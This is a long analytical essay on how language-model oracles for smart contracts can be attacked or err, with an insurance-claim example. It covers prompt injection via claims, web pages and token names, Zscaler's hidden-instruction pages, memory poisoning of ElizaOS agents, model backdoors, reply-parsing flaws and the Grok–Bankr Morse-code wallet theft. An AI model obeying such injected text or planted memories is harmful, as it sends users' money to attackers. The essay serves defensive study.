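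Language models control very little money in cryptocurrency so far. Freysa's first three prizes totaled about $81,000. Prediction markets show how quickly the stakes could grow. Polymarket, one of the largest, handled over $33 billion in trades in 2025, according to Kota. However, it settles its markets through an optimistic oracle, and people vote on disputed answers.

A small pool's security record is also hard to interpret. A contract that has held a few thousand dollars for a year without a theft may be secure, or it may have held too little money to attract a skilled attacker.

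## How can an attacker change what the model tells the contract?

The insurance contract pays out based on a single word from the model, and an attacker can influence that word at almost every step between the claim and the payment. Any policyholder can reach some of these steps, while others require a break-in or access to the model before anyone uses it.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, give a compact way to describe most of these attacks. They call everything the model reads before it acts its context, and divide it into four parts:

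*c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*)

Here *p* is what a user writes, *d* is data from outside, *k* is fixed background knowledge and *h* is the saved history of earlier interactions. For the insurance claim, *p* is the claimant's account, *d* is the repair report and *k* roughly corresponds to the policy and the standing instructions. If the model judges each claim without any record of earlier ones, *h* is empty.

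Given *c*, the model assigns a probability to each possible action. The attacker inserts some text, δ, into one part of the context to make a chosen action more likely. If the text goes into the repair report, the model reads

*c*\* = (*p*, *d* ⊕ δ, *k*, *h*)

where ⊕ means that the attacker has inserted δ into *d*. There is usually a limit on the length of δ, as there was for messages in the Freysa contest.

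An attacker can also tamper with the model itself, or exploit the code that turns its reply into PAY or REJECT, without changing the context.

| What the attacker uses | Who can write there | Cost to the attacker | What the contract sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's account | Any policyholder | One claim | A signed PAY |
| Linked repair report | Whoever controls the page, often the claimant | A web page | A signed PAY and a link that may later stop working |
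| Search results | Anyone who can get a page to rank highly | A domain name and some promotion | A signed PAY |
| Token names and other text on the blockchain | Anyone | A transaction fee | A signed PAY or, from an agent, a signed transfer |
| Saved memory | Anyone who can talk to the agent, or an intruder in its database | A message or a break-in | A signed answer or transfer, perhaps weeks later |
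| Weights or training data | The model's developer, people who publish altered copies, and people whose writing ends up in the training data | Usually high | Normal answers until a trigger appears |
| Code that reads the reply | The oracle operator, though a claimant can influence the reply | A break-in, or a claim that confuses the code | A signed PAY, even if the model rejected the claim |

The last column hardly varies, so the contract's own records would rarely reveal that an attack had happened.

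### Why models confuse evidence with instructions

Patlan and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a customer types a database command into a field meant for a name and badly written software runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the software's own command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

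A language model receives the developer's instructions and the claimant's material through the same channel, the prompt. The surrounding software can mark where one ends and the other begins, but the markers are also tokens in the prompt. Training makes the model more likely to follow text in one place than in another, but nothing in the model's design enforces this learned tendency. Every token in the prompt can affect the probability of the next token the model generates.

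The model can't simply ignore the repair report either, because the verdict is supposed to depend on it. If a plumber writes that the pipe burst without warning, the model should be more likely to answer PAY. But the report might also say that an assessor has already approved the claim. That could be a relevant fact, a lie or a disguised order, and the model can't tell which from the wording alone. A filter that deleted everything resembling an instruction would also delete a plumber's advice to replace the valve.

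An attacker may only need to shift the model's probabilities slightly. Suppose the model gives PAY a 45% probability on a weak claim, and the oracle always takes the more probable answer. Text that raises the probability to 51% changes the oracle's answer from always REJECT to always PAY. Someone who wants an agent to send them money has to get it to write a whole transaction, with the right address and amount, but the insurance model only chooses between two words, and the contract accepts either.

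### Instructions in the claim and on the web

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker's text is in the prompt that a user writes, which in the insurance example is the claimant's account. This is the easiest attack on the insurance contract because any policyholder can submit an account. However, the account stays on the blockchain, where investigators can read it.

A careful attacker would probably put the instructions in the linked repair report, making the injection indirect. The blockchain records only the link. The attacker's web server can send one version of the report to the oracle's software and a cleaner one to anyone who opens the link in a browser. After the payment, the attacker can delete both versions.

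Patlan and colleagues tested indirect injection on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building AI agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Agents built with it managed over $25 million in early 2025. The researchers gave an agent a wallet and an X account and had it post and answer replies. One reply asked it to transfer 0.001 ether to another address, and it did so on a test network. They then repeated the request on Ethereum's mainnet, and the agent sent them real money.

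The attack required no technical skill. The researchers stopped it simply by wrapping text from X in tags and telling the model to treat anything inside them as untrusted data. However, this defence failed if the agent's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, because the agent's saved history then contained a similar transaction, which made the attacker's request look normal.

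If the oracle searches the web for evidence, an attacker can publish a page and try to get it into the results, without having to send the model a link. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes criminals doing this to reach agents that can make payments. Mascellino (2026) reported the findings on 6 July in an article with the same title.

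One site that Zscaler found posed as documentation for programming software. Its creators filled the page with search terms that a developer or their AI agent might use to fix an error. In hidden text, they told agents that a $3 licence key was required and explained how to pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether. Anyone who paid received a fake key. The page's formatting placed the hidden text far off the screen, so a person using a browser would not see it, but an agent reading the underlying code would. The creators repeated the demand in the page's structured data, which is meant for search engines and which some agents may trust more than ordinary text.

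Zscaler built an agent with web browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it in an isolated environment with no real money. Of the 26 language models the company tried in the agent, four made the payment: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Meta's Llama. All four are now older models, and Zscaler doesn't report how often each one failed. But an attacker needs only one page to reach every agent that finds it, so the attack could be worth the effort even if only a small share of agents are vulnerable.

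It is unclear whether any agent ever paid the site. The attacker's Ethereum address had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suggests in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. The attacker also had ten software repositories that linked to similar sites. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, also reports indirect prompt injection on the live web.

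### Text stored on the blockchain

Blockchain data can be untrustworthy even after validators have agreed on it, because they check only that a transaction follows the rules. These rules usually let people write whatever they like in a text field. For example, anyone who creates a token can choose its name, then send the token to a stranger's wallet for a transaction fee, normally without the stranger's permission.

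An agent that lists the contents of its wallet would then read a token name written by an attacker. An insurance oracle could have the same problem if it checks a claimant's past transactions for signs of fraud, because the claimant can fill that history with tokens whose names contain messages to the model. Patlan and colleagues list blockchain data among the sources attackers can poison, although their attacks on ElizaOS used social media, chat messages and a database.

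Agents also read descriptions of the tools they can use, such as a service that exchanges one token for another. Algithami warns that a malicious description could manipulate an agent's behaviour. The attacker would have to get the agent's developer to install the tool, or get the agent to choose it from a public list.

### False evidence

A fraudster can also forge an invoice that contains no instructions. The model reads the invoice, applies the policy correctly and answers PAY. It is working as its developers intended, but the forgery has deceived it in the same way it could deceive a human adjuster.

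So even a model that never followed an injected instruction would still pay some false claims. A forged invoice can also be harder to detect than an injected instruction. The instruction may work even for a claim with no merit, but it looks strange to anyone who finds it. The invoice has to fit the policy and the rest of the file, but if it does, an investigator who reads every word may find nothing wrong.

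Patlan and colleagues describe a version of this attack on trading agents that follow opinion on social media. The attacker buys a token, then praises it from many fake accounts on X or the chat platform Discord. The agent treats the praise as a sign of growing demand and buys at an inflated price, and the attacker sells. Each post could pass as one person's opinion, and the agent mistakenly counts the posts as independent.

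As with Oraclize, better proof of where a document came from helps only in part. It can't show that the document is true, although Allen and colleagues note that a trustworthy source is often a good sign. Relying on the source works for a flight delay because the contract's developer chooses it in advance, but in the insurance case the claimant chooses the link. An oracle could prove beyond doubt that the repair report came from a plumber's website, even if the claimant had registered that website the day before.

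Attackers can combine forged evidence with injected instructions. Another site that Zscaler found imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. The site contained hidden instructions for language models to ignore their earlier instructions and present the site as the authoritative source for DeBank. The page also contained false evidence, including a user trust score of 9.9 out of 10 and structured data that named the real DeBank domain as its publisher.

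Zscaler used this page to test 26 models. Each model received the text of one or more web pages and had to decide which addresses to trust, which is close to what the insurance model does. No model accepted the fake when the real DeBank site was among the pages. When Zscaler left out the real site but included other sources, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake. When the models saw only the fake site, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

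These results are encouraging, but they cover only one rather crude attack. They also suggest that a judge is easier to deceive when it has nothing to compare the evidence with, which is usually the case for the insurance model. An oracle operator can look up the real DeBank's address, but nobody has a genuine report on the claimant's kitchen to compare with the forged one.

The test also used a fixed page that the attackers had aimed at search engines and chatbots. An attacker with a copy of the insurance model to practice on could rewrite the page repeatedly until that model accepted it, and the test did not measure the effect of doing this.

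### Planted memories

Many agents save information from one conversation and use it in later ones. This makes them more useful, but it also lets an attacker write something today that affects a different person's transaction next month.

Patlan and colleagues demonstrated this on ElizaOS, which kept its entire conversation history in a database shared by all users and platforms. The attacker sent the agent a long Discord message that began and ended with harmless text. The middle imitated the format of the agent's records and contained a made-up exchange about transferring cryptocurrency. The agent answered only the last line, a question about flowers, but it saved the whole message.

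Later, a user on X asked the agent to transfer ether. The agent retrieved the false history and sent the ether to the attacker's address instead. The transfer took place on a test network, so nobody lost real money. The victim's request was legitimate, so checking only the request would have found nothing suspicious. The attacker had never spoken to the victim or used the same platform.

An attacker can also change the agent's database directly, without talking to the agent. The researchers did this with an ElizaOS add-on for Cosmos, another family of blockchains. They wrote a false instruction into the agent's memory, which redirected a legitimate transfer on a test network. This attack is harder because it requires access to the database, but many ElizaOS agents kept their data with online storage services, where a stolen password or a wrong setting might be enough to get in.

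The researchers built a benchmark, CrAIBench, to measure how well such attacks work. Its main part has 564 attacks on 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wants, such as buying a different token or changing a vote. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The experiments delivered similar malicious text in two ways. Prompt injection placed it in data that the agent looked up during the task, surrounded by the most effective wording from earlier research, which addressed the model by name and mentioned the user. Memory injection placed it in what looked like a summary of the agent's past actions, with only a neutral introduction. Planted memories worked better on every model, even though the wording gave prompt injection an advantage.

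The gap between prompt injection and planted memories was largest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced model tested. Prompt injection almost never worked on it, while planted memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Telling agents to ask for confirmation before they moved money didn't solve the problem. An attacker can plant a false memory that the user has already approved the action, and the agent has little reason to doubt what appears to be its own record.

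The researchers inserted the false memories themselves, so the 55.1% figure measures how often an attack succeeds once a memory is in place. If an attacker could plant a false memory in one attempt out of five, the chance of redirecting any given later transfer would be 0.2 × 55.1%, or about 11%. But one planted memory can affect many people. If ten users each later ask the agent for one transfer, a single attempt redirects 1.1 transfers on average. The tested models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be less likely to act on false memories.

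In a smaller test, Patlan and colleagues tried to make a web-browsing agent leak a user's name, address and date of birth. Without defences, prompt injection and false entries planted in the agent's history both worked more than 80% of the time. Security instructions and markers around outside text stopped most of the prompt injections, but a single false entry still sometimes worked. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) describes a related attack on agents that save a plan for a long task. The attacker changes the saved plan, and the agent carries out the attacker's steps as though they were its own.

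The insurance model avoids all of this if it starts every claim with an empty history. But an operator might prefer to let it consult earlier decisions so that it treats similar claims alike. A fraudster could then submit a claim they expect to lose, just to put a false precedent in the records, and use that precedent to get the next claim paid.

### Poisoned models

An attacker who can influence a model's training may not need to put any instructions in a claim. Allen and colleagues list two such attacks among the risks to AI systems that invest money. In data poisoning, the attacker adds misleading examples to the model's training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

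A model could judge claims accurately but always answer PAY when the account contains a certain odd phrase. An operator could test it on 10,000 old claims and find nothing wrong, because no honest claimant would have used the phrase. Reading the weights wouldn't reveal the trigger either.

Employees of the company that trains the model are best placed to change what it tells the contract. Outsiders can try to get text into the training data by publishing it online, but they can't be sure that it will be included or have the intended effect. Downloadable models are easier for them to tamper with. Patlan and colleagues note that anyone can retrain one and distribute the result, so an attacker could add a backdoor. The attacker would then have to persuade an oracle operator to use the altered copy, for instance by advertising it as especially good at insurance claims.

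Poisoning a model would work against every contract that used it, but it takes a lot of effort, and simply asking an agent for money has sometimes worked. No known theft from a smart contract has involved a poisoned model, though the method could become more attractive as contracts hold more money.

### From a reply to a verdict

The contract may receive the wrong verdict even when the model's reply is correct, because it is easy to make mistakes in the code that extracts the verdict from the reply.

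Suppose a repair report contains an injected instruction to answer PAY, and the model detects it. The model's reply first describes the instruction, then refuses to follow it and gives the verdict REJECT. If a poorly written program just searches the reply for the word PAY, it finds the word in that description. The oracle then signs PAY, and the contract transfers $5,000. The attack succeeds because of a flaw in about three lines of ordinary code, even though the model resisted it. The same program might also approve a claim when the model writes that "no PAYMENT is due".

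If the program instead read only the last word, an attacker would try to make the reply end with their own text, perhaps by asking the model to quote the report in full after its decision. It is safer to require a reply with one field that can hold only PAY or REJECT, and to discard anything else. Even then, if a very long report makes the model run out of space before it reaches a verdict, the attacker can trigger the rule for missing answers whenever that helps them.

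Anyone who can change this code can bypass the model, as can a thief with the signing key. Ordinary claimants can't edit the code, but they can influence every reply it processes. If the code is public, they can work out in advance which replies it misreads.

### The Grok and Bankr theft

The best-known theft of this kind also depended on how one program handled another's output. Grok is a chatbot that answers people publicly on X. Bankr is a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency with plain-language instructions, including in posts on X, where its account is called Bankrbot. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok had one.

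The wallet dated from March 2025. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), a user asked Grok to suggest a token for Bankrbot to create. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot created it. Grok's wallet lacked the 5 million Bankr tokens that the service then required, so a member of the Bankr community sent them. DRB's market value later passed $30 million. Other users got Grok to launch 16 more tokens, and trading fees earned the wallet over half a million dollars.

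Bankr's anonymous founder then stopped the bot from responding to Grok, which he said was "not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". The Block reported no theft at the time, and the OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, found no evidence of harm. The March 2025 events were therefore a warning about the same wallet rather than an earlier theft from it.

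The theft happened on 4 May 2026, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account. Grok's wallet had acquired a Bankr Club Membership, a digital token that gave it wider powers to transfer money. The attacker then posted a message containing Morse code to Grok on X. Grok translated the code into English and posted the result, which tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send tokens to a certain address. Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner and transferred 3 billion DRB.

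BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had sent Grok the membership as a gift. If so, the attacker expanded the wallet's powers just by sending it something, much as the helpful community member did in 2025. The attacker quickly moved the DRB to a second wallet and sold it, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

Bankr's old block on Grok would have prevented the theft. The founder said the developers lost it when they rewrote the agent, and Bankr has since added a stronger one.

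The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, but some of the story remains uncertain. The attacker's post is gone, and CryptoSlate could not examine it. The account of the Morse code comes from other people's posts about the incident, and the message may have used additional tricks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* therefore qualifies most of the steps with "reportedly" or "allegedly".

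Estimates of the loss also differ. BeInCrypto values the tokens at about $174,000 when Bankr sent them, but its headline gives $150,000. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database gives about $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated summary, contains two different ranges. All the reports give 3 billion DRB as the amount, so they differ mainly on the price. $200,000 is a third more than $150,000, and a small token's price can easily move that much in a day. The attacker may have received less than any of these figures, because selling so many tokens at once tends to push the price down.

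Bankr's founder said that the attacker had returned 80% of the money (about $139,000 at BeInCrypto's valuation) and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. Some reports described the remaining 20% as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group named the DRB Task Force disagreed, calling the incident theft and saying that the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

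The attack did not require Grok to break any of its rules. Translating Morse code is harmless, and a safety test of Grok alone would probably have passed the reply. Bankrbot carried out a clearly worded order from the account that controlled the wallet. The danger came from the connection between the two systems, because anything an attacker could get Grok to write could become a payment order.

### What this means for contracts

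In the Bankr case, Bankrbot accepted an order from a public post and moved tokens worth over $150,000 from an agent's wallet. The blockchain processed a valid transfer, and no contract relied on a model's decision. The insurance contract would be harder to rob this way because it accepts answers only from a particular service and only about open claims, and each answer can release at most $5,000.

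The case is still relevant to contracts that rely on models. It shows that people will attack a model for money without being invited to, which the Freysa contest could not show. It also shows how an attacker can succeed by exploiting the software that acts on the model's output, even when the model behaves normally. An oracle that extracts a verdict from a model's reply is such software.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a large theft from a smart contract that itself calls a language model. Allen and colleagues argue that attacks on AI-run investments are more than theoretical, but they cite the ElizaOS research by Patlan and colleagues as their example rather than a theft.

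This is only weak evidence that such contracts are safe. Few of them hold much money, and smaller thefts could easily go unnoticed. The Bankr theft was obvious because 3 billion tokens left a well-known wallet at once. A successful false insurance claim leaves the same public record as an honest one, a $5,000 payment to one policyholder.

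## How often is the model wrong when nobody is attacking it?

A model can misjudge an honest claim even when the file contains no forged invoice or hidden instruction. There appears to be no public record of how often language models get insurance claims wrong. The best evidence comes from prediction markets, which offer thousands of questions with written rules and recorded outcomes. Traders have money at stake, which gives them a reason to challenge mistakes.

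Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed Polymarket's record from the blockchain and counted 185,550 questions. Polymarket settles them through an optimistic oracle run by UMA, a project whose token holders vote on contested answers. The record contains 159,447 proposed answers, each backed by a bond from its proposer, and 1,604 disputes, or about one per 100 proposals. Researchers can give a model the same questions and compare its answers with the outcomes.

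Most of these questions are about public events, which several news organisations may have reported independently. The insurance model works from a file that the claimant put together, so it could easily be wrong more often.

### Two tests from 2025

*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025), a study for Chainlink Labs, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets that had each attracted over $100,000 in trades. The researchers' software rewrote each question to make its dates explicit, collected the full text of relevant web pages, and had the model work out the answer from them. The model was right 89.3% of the time and gave about 178 wrong answers. Its accuracy was 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics.

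Even 89.3% may be too high. Kota points out that the test did not exclude events GPT-4o might have read about in training, and that heavily traded markets tend to get a lot of news coverage.

UMA tested its own system, the Optimistic Truth Bot, and later accounts disagree about its accuracy. Allen and colleagues give 75%, while Kota gives about 90% in one passage and 78% in another. UMA (2025) reported in June that the bot had processed over 3,000 markets and was right about 78% of the time overall, and 95% of the time on markets that ended in a clear yes or no. The report's opening summary gives "upwards of 90%", which is probably where Kota's 90% comes from. The 78% was a running average, so the 75% may reflect a different date.

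The 95% figure excludes markets that split the money equally between the two sides and those where the correct answer was that it was too early to tell. UMA says the gap between 78% and 95% is mostly due to the bot being designed to hold back when the evidence was weak. Holding back only delays a payment, while a wrong yes sends money to the wrong person. The 78% figure therefore overstates the bot's risk, but the 95% figure understates it, because a contract can't exclude in advance the questions that will turn out to have no clear answer.

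The bot also had help that an insurance model wouldn't get. In its July description of the design, UMA (2025) explains that the bot ran only after a person had proposed an answer, which was a sign that evidence existed. The software then marked the bot's answer unsafe if the market price implied at least an 85% chance of the opposite outcome.

For sports results and asset prices, the bot ran a short program that fetched the answer from a data service. It was right on 99.3% of these questions, but an ordinary oracle could have answered most of them without a language model.

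Both tests are now dated. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) reports that a prototype from about a year earlier was only 60% accurate, so the technology was already improving quickly.

### The human baseline

UMA compares its bot with a human figure of 98.2%, which is the share of proposals that nobody disputed. Allen and colleagues describe this figure as the accuracy of human answers, but it counts wrong answers as successes if nobody challenged them and correct answers as failures if somebody did. UMA says more than 80% of disputes are about timing, so people challenge the substance of only about 0.4% of proposals.

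UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) gives a better measure, based on three months of settled Polymarket proposals. A group of 37 experienced proposers submitted 96% of them and were right 99.7% of the time. Everyone else was right 85.8% of the time, which puts overall accuracy at about 99.1%. UMA picked the 37 partly for their accuracy over the same three months, which inflates the group's accuracy but not the overall figure.

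On these figures, people made about one mistake per 100 proposals, while the bot made about five per 100 on clear questions. The comparison is a little unfair to the bot, because people could choose which questions to answer and wait until they were sure. They also risked losing a bond if they were wrong.

The human baseline has since improved. In September 2025, Polymarket began restricting who could propose answers, and UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% in the first month.

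### Newer models

The most recent models in a comparable public test appear to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used them to settle 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. Three Gemini agents searched the web for each answer, and a Claude agent settled any disagreement.

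An expert checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, at an average of 13 minutes each, and found four mistakes. Two were wrong yes-or-no answers. In the other two, the system should have annulled the question because the required data was unavailable. Assuming at the outset that every error rate was equally likely, the researchers estimated the true rate at (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%. The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, so a check of 100 cases can't reliably distinguish a good system from one that makes several times as many mistakes.

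These questions were also unusually clear-cut. AI agents wrote 14,073 questions, and the researchers kept only about one in nine, discarding any that other agents considered even slightly ambiguous. An insurer would have to decide ambiguous claims too. The smaller and older models that Kota tested individually were right only 81–82% of the time on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket.

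The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and probably make fewer mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of them, so it is unclear how many fewer.

### Disputed markets

A contract needs good judgement most when people disagree about the answer. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that UMA had since settled. They ran each model three times per market and compared its majority answer with UMA's outcome.

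| Model | Agreed with UMA's outcome | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The best three models did about as well on disputed markets as GPT-4o had done on all kinds of markets a year earlier. However, many of the disputes may have been easy to settle. Most disputes on Polymarket are about timing, and Nechepurenko explains that a first dispute can reset the question. If nobody disputes the next answer, the market settles without a vote. The researchers also relied on the prompt to stop the models from using information published after UMA's decision, so the models could have used some later news.

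Even where UMA's token holders did vote, a model could agree with them and still be wrong. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that a *Wall Street Journal* analysis found some voters had bets on the markets they were judging. Nechepurenko also cautions that an outcome the oracle treats as final is not a claim about "metaphysical truth".

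DeepSeek disagreed with UMA's outcome in 10.4% of the 259 markets. Suppose UMA was wrong in 5% of the 259. If DeepSeek was right every time UMA was wrong, its real error rate was 10.4% − 5% = 5.4%. If it repeated all of UMA's mistakes, the rate was 10.4% + 5% = 15.4%. The agreement score alone isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules and dates. They used 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Four models scored between 40% and 57%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best but flagged only about a third of the disputed markets. An insurer probably couldn't rely on models like these to find the troublesome clauses in a policy before selling it.

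The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from events outside the rules, such as conflicting news reports. Their results don't establish this, because the models may have missed ambiguities in the rules, and some of the largest disputes have been over the meaning of a single word.

### How models get the answer wrong

One of these disputes was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. Wen and colleagues write that he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and that traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. The market had over $200 million in trades, and UMA's voters settled it as "No". In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran got stuck because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

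More precise wording can create new problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power, which the rules defined to include being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, that might cover missing a meeting because he was stuck in a lift. A more capable model can explain both readings, but it can't discover which one the market's creator intended if the creator never considered the question.

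The rules can also change after a market opens. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators, most issued after the oracle had received the question but before anyone proposed an answer. A model that reads only the original wording may apply the wrong rule.

Models also make mistakes about the order of events. Vass and colleagues found that GPT-4o had trouble working out whether a web page was written before or after the event the model was checking. It also had trouble with questions such as whether a rise in interest rates came before or after a report on economic growth. An insurance model could similarly conclude that a pipe burst after the policy began when it burst the day before.

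UMA's bot was right on 72% of questions like how often Donald Trump said "steel mill" at a rally, even after UMA excluded questions that couldn't be answered yet. Such questions are hard partly because nobody publishes the count, so the bot had to find the right video, get a usable transcript and count the words.

A model can also reason sensibly from incomplete evidence and still be wrong. In one of Kota's examples, three models had to decide whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. The search returned ten articles listing hosts, none of which mentioned him, and all three models answered no, but he did host. In another case, the models had to decide whether the S&P 500 share index had passed a certain level in 2025, but the search found only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three treated the lack of a report as evidence that the index hadn't passed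 that level, although it had.

Sometimes a model invents part of the question. Kota's models had to check whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One treated the question as being about a performer named Star and answered no, with 75% confidence. The other two answered that the word wasn't in the lyrics, which was also false. Bosse and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Pro tended to rely on the short extracts in Google's search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed those sources.

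In all three of Kota's examples above, the models answered no when the correct answer was yes. The same mistake in the insurance contract would hurt an honest claimant rather than the pool. Three examples don't establish a pattern, but a model would plausibly answer no when it finds no evidence. A fraudster wants the model to answer yes wrongly, and can supply evidence for that answer.

### Attackers choose the cases

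An average error rate describes what happens when cases arrive in the same mix as in the test. If type *i* makes up a share *q*ᵢ of claims and the model gets a share *e*ᵢ of that type wrong, the average error rate is

*E* = Σ *q*ᵢ*e*ᵢ.

An attacker can choose the claim type with the highest *e*ᵢ and submit nothing else, so it no longer matters how common that type is among ordinary claims.

Suppose the insurance policy excludes slow leaks, which make up 1% of ordinary claims. The model mistakes every slow leak for a sudden burst and pays, but it judges all other claims correctly. Its average error rate is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 0% = 1%. Among 200 ordinary claims, it would wrongly pay about two, costing $10,000 in total.

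Suppose someone notices the mistake and learns to write slow-leak claims. The model still gets 99% of ordinary claims right but gets every one of this person's claims wrong. A hundred such claims, filed under different policies, would empty the $500,000 pool. If attackers submitted 10% of claims, the overall error rate would rise from 1% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

Adding ordinary claims to the test may not reveal the weakness. If slow leaks made up one claim in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 claims would have a 90% chance of containing none. The developer could measure perfect accuracy and still have a model that pays every slow-leak claim. Referring uncertain claims to a person would help only if the model was uncertain about slow leaks.

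Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 96% of the disputed markets. Such consistency is usually good in a judge, but it also makes this kind of weakness more useful to an attacker, because a claim that fools the model once will probably fool it again.

A person may exploit the mistake without thinking of it as an attack. A plumber who writes many repair reports might notice that claims succeed when the report says "burst" and start using the word more freely. Rejected claimants might share advice about which descriptions work. The mix of claims would gradually shift towards those the model gets wrong, making the original test less relevant.

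UMA reports that some users on Polymarket have encouraged newcomers to propose wrong answers, then profited by disputing them.

A trader could profit from a model's mistakes without sending it any text. Suppose a model settles prediction markets about what politicians say and gets 28% of them wrong, as UMA's bot did. After a speech, when the right answer is obvious, the trader buys shares in the wrong answer for 5 cents each. Each share pays $1 if the model makes a mistake, so the expected profit is 0.28 × $1 − $0.05 = $0.23 per share.

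Other traders would probably notice and push up the price. UMA's comparison with the market price would also flag the wrong answer, because traders would be giving the other outcome a 95% chance. That check wouldn't work for an insurance claim, which has no market price.

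## Does proving which model ran make its answer safe?

The company that runs the insurance model can cheat without touching the blockchain. It could send claims to a cheaper model and keep the savings, add a sentence to the prompt, or sign PAY for a friend whose claim the model had rejected. The contract would receive a valid signature each time. Qu, Sun and colleagues warn in *zkGPT* that companies may secretly use smaller models to save money. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that customers can't check a model's hidden instructions, numerical precision or how much reasoning the provider let it do.

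Reading the answers closely doesn't help much in identifying which model wrote them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that output is unreliable evidence of its source, and the insurance contract receives only a one-word answer.

Verified inference addresses this by fixing the model in advance. The operator publishes a commitment to it, a short fingerprint computed from the weights that changes if even one weight changes. For each claim, the operator then has to show that

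*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *W* is the set of weights behind the fingerprint, *x* is the whole prompt, *r* is the random numbers used to pick tokens, *y* is the reply, and *F* is the procedure for running the model.

An operator who can choose the random numbers, *r*, could rerun the model until it gives the answer they want. If the model gives PAY a 10% probability on the friend's claim, 22 runs would have a 90% chance of producing at least one PAY, and that run would be genuine. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that removes this choice by computing *r* from the prompt, the fingerprint and a number that the customer supplies. Always taking the most probable token would also remove it.

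### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment encrypts a program's memory so that the computer's owner can't read it. The processor also computes a fingerprint of the code it loads. After the model answers, the processor uses a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified to sign a report containing the fingerprint and the answer. The contract checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.

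The model runs only once, so the delay should be close to that of an ordinary reply. The protected hardware limits how large the model can be. Allen and colleagues call the approach highly efficient, although they mention a high overhead for programs that move a lot of data in and out.

Users of this hardware have to trust its manufacturer. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the chip company AMD's version, they have to assume that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, keeps its root keys safe and has no exploitable flaws in its security firmware. They also have to trust whoever has physical access to the machine, which for the insurance contract may be the same operator the hardware is supposed to keep honest.

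### The 2025 attacks

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on this hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker attaches a small device called an interposer to the computer's memory to watch or redirect the data passing through it. According to SecurityWeek, the first two worked only on DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, the type used in the latest protected servers from Intel and AMD.

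In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

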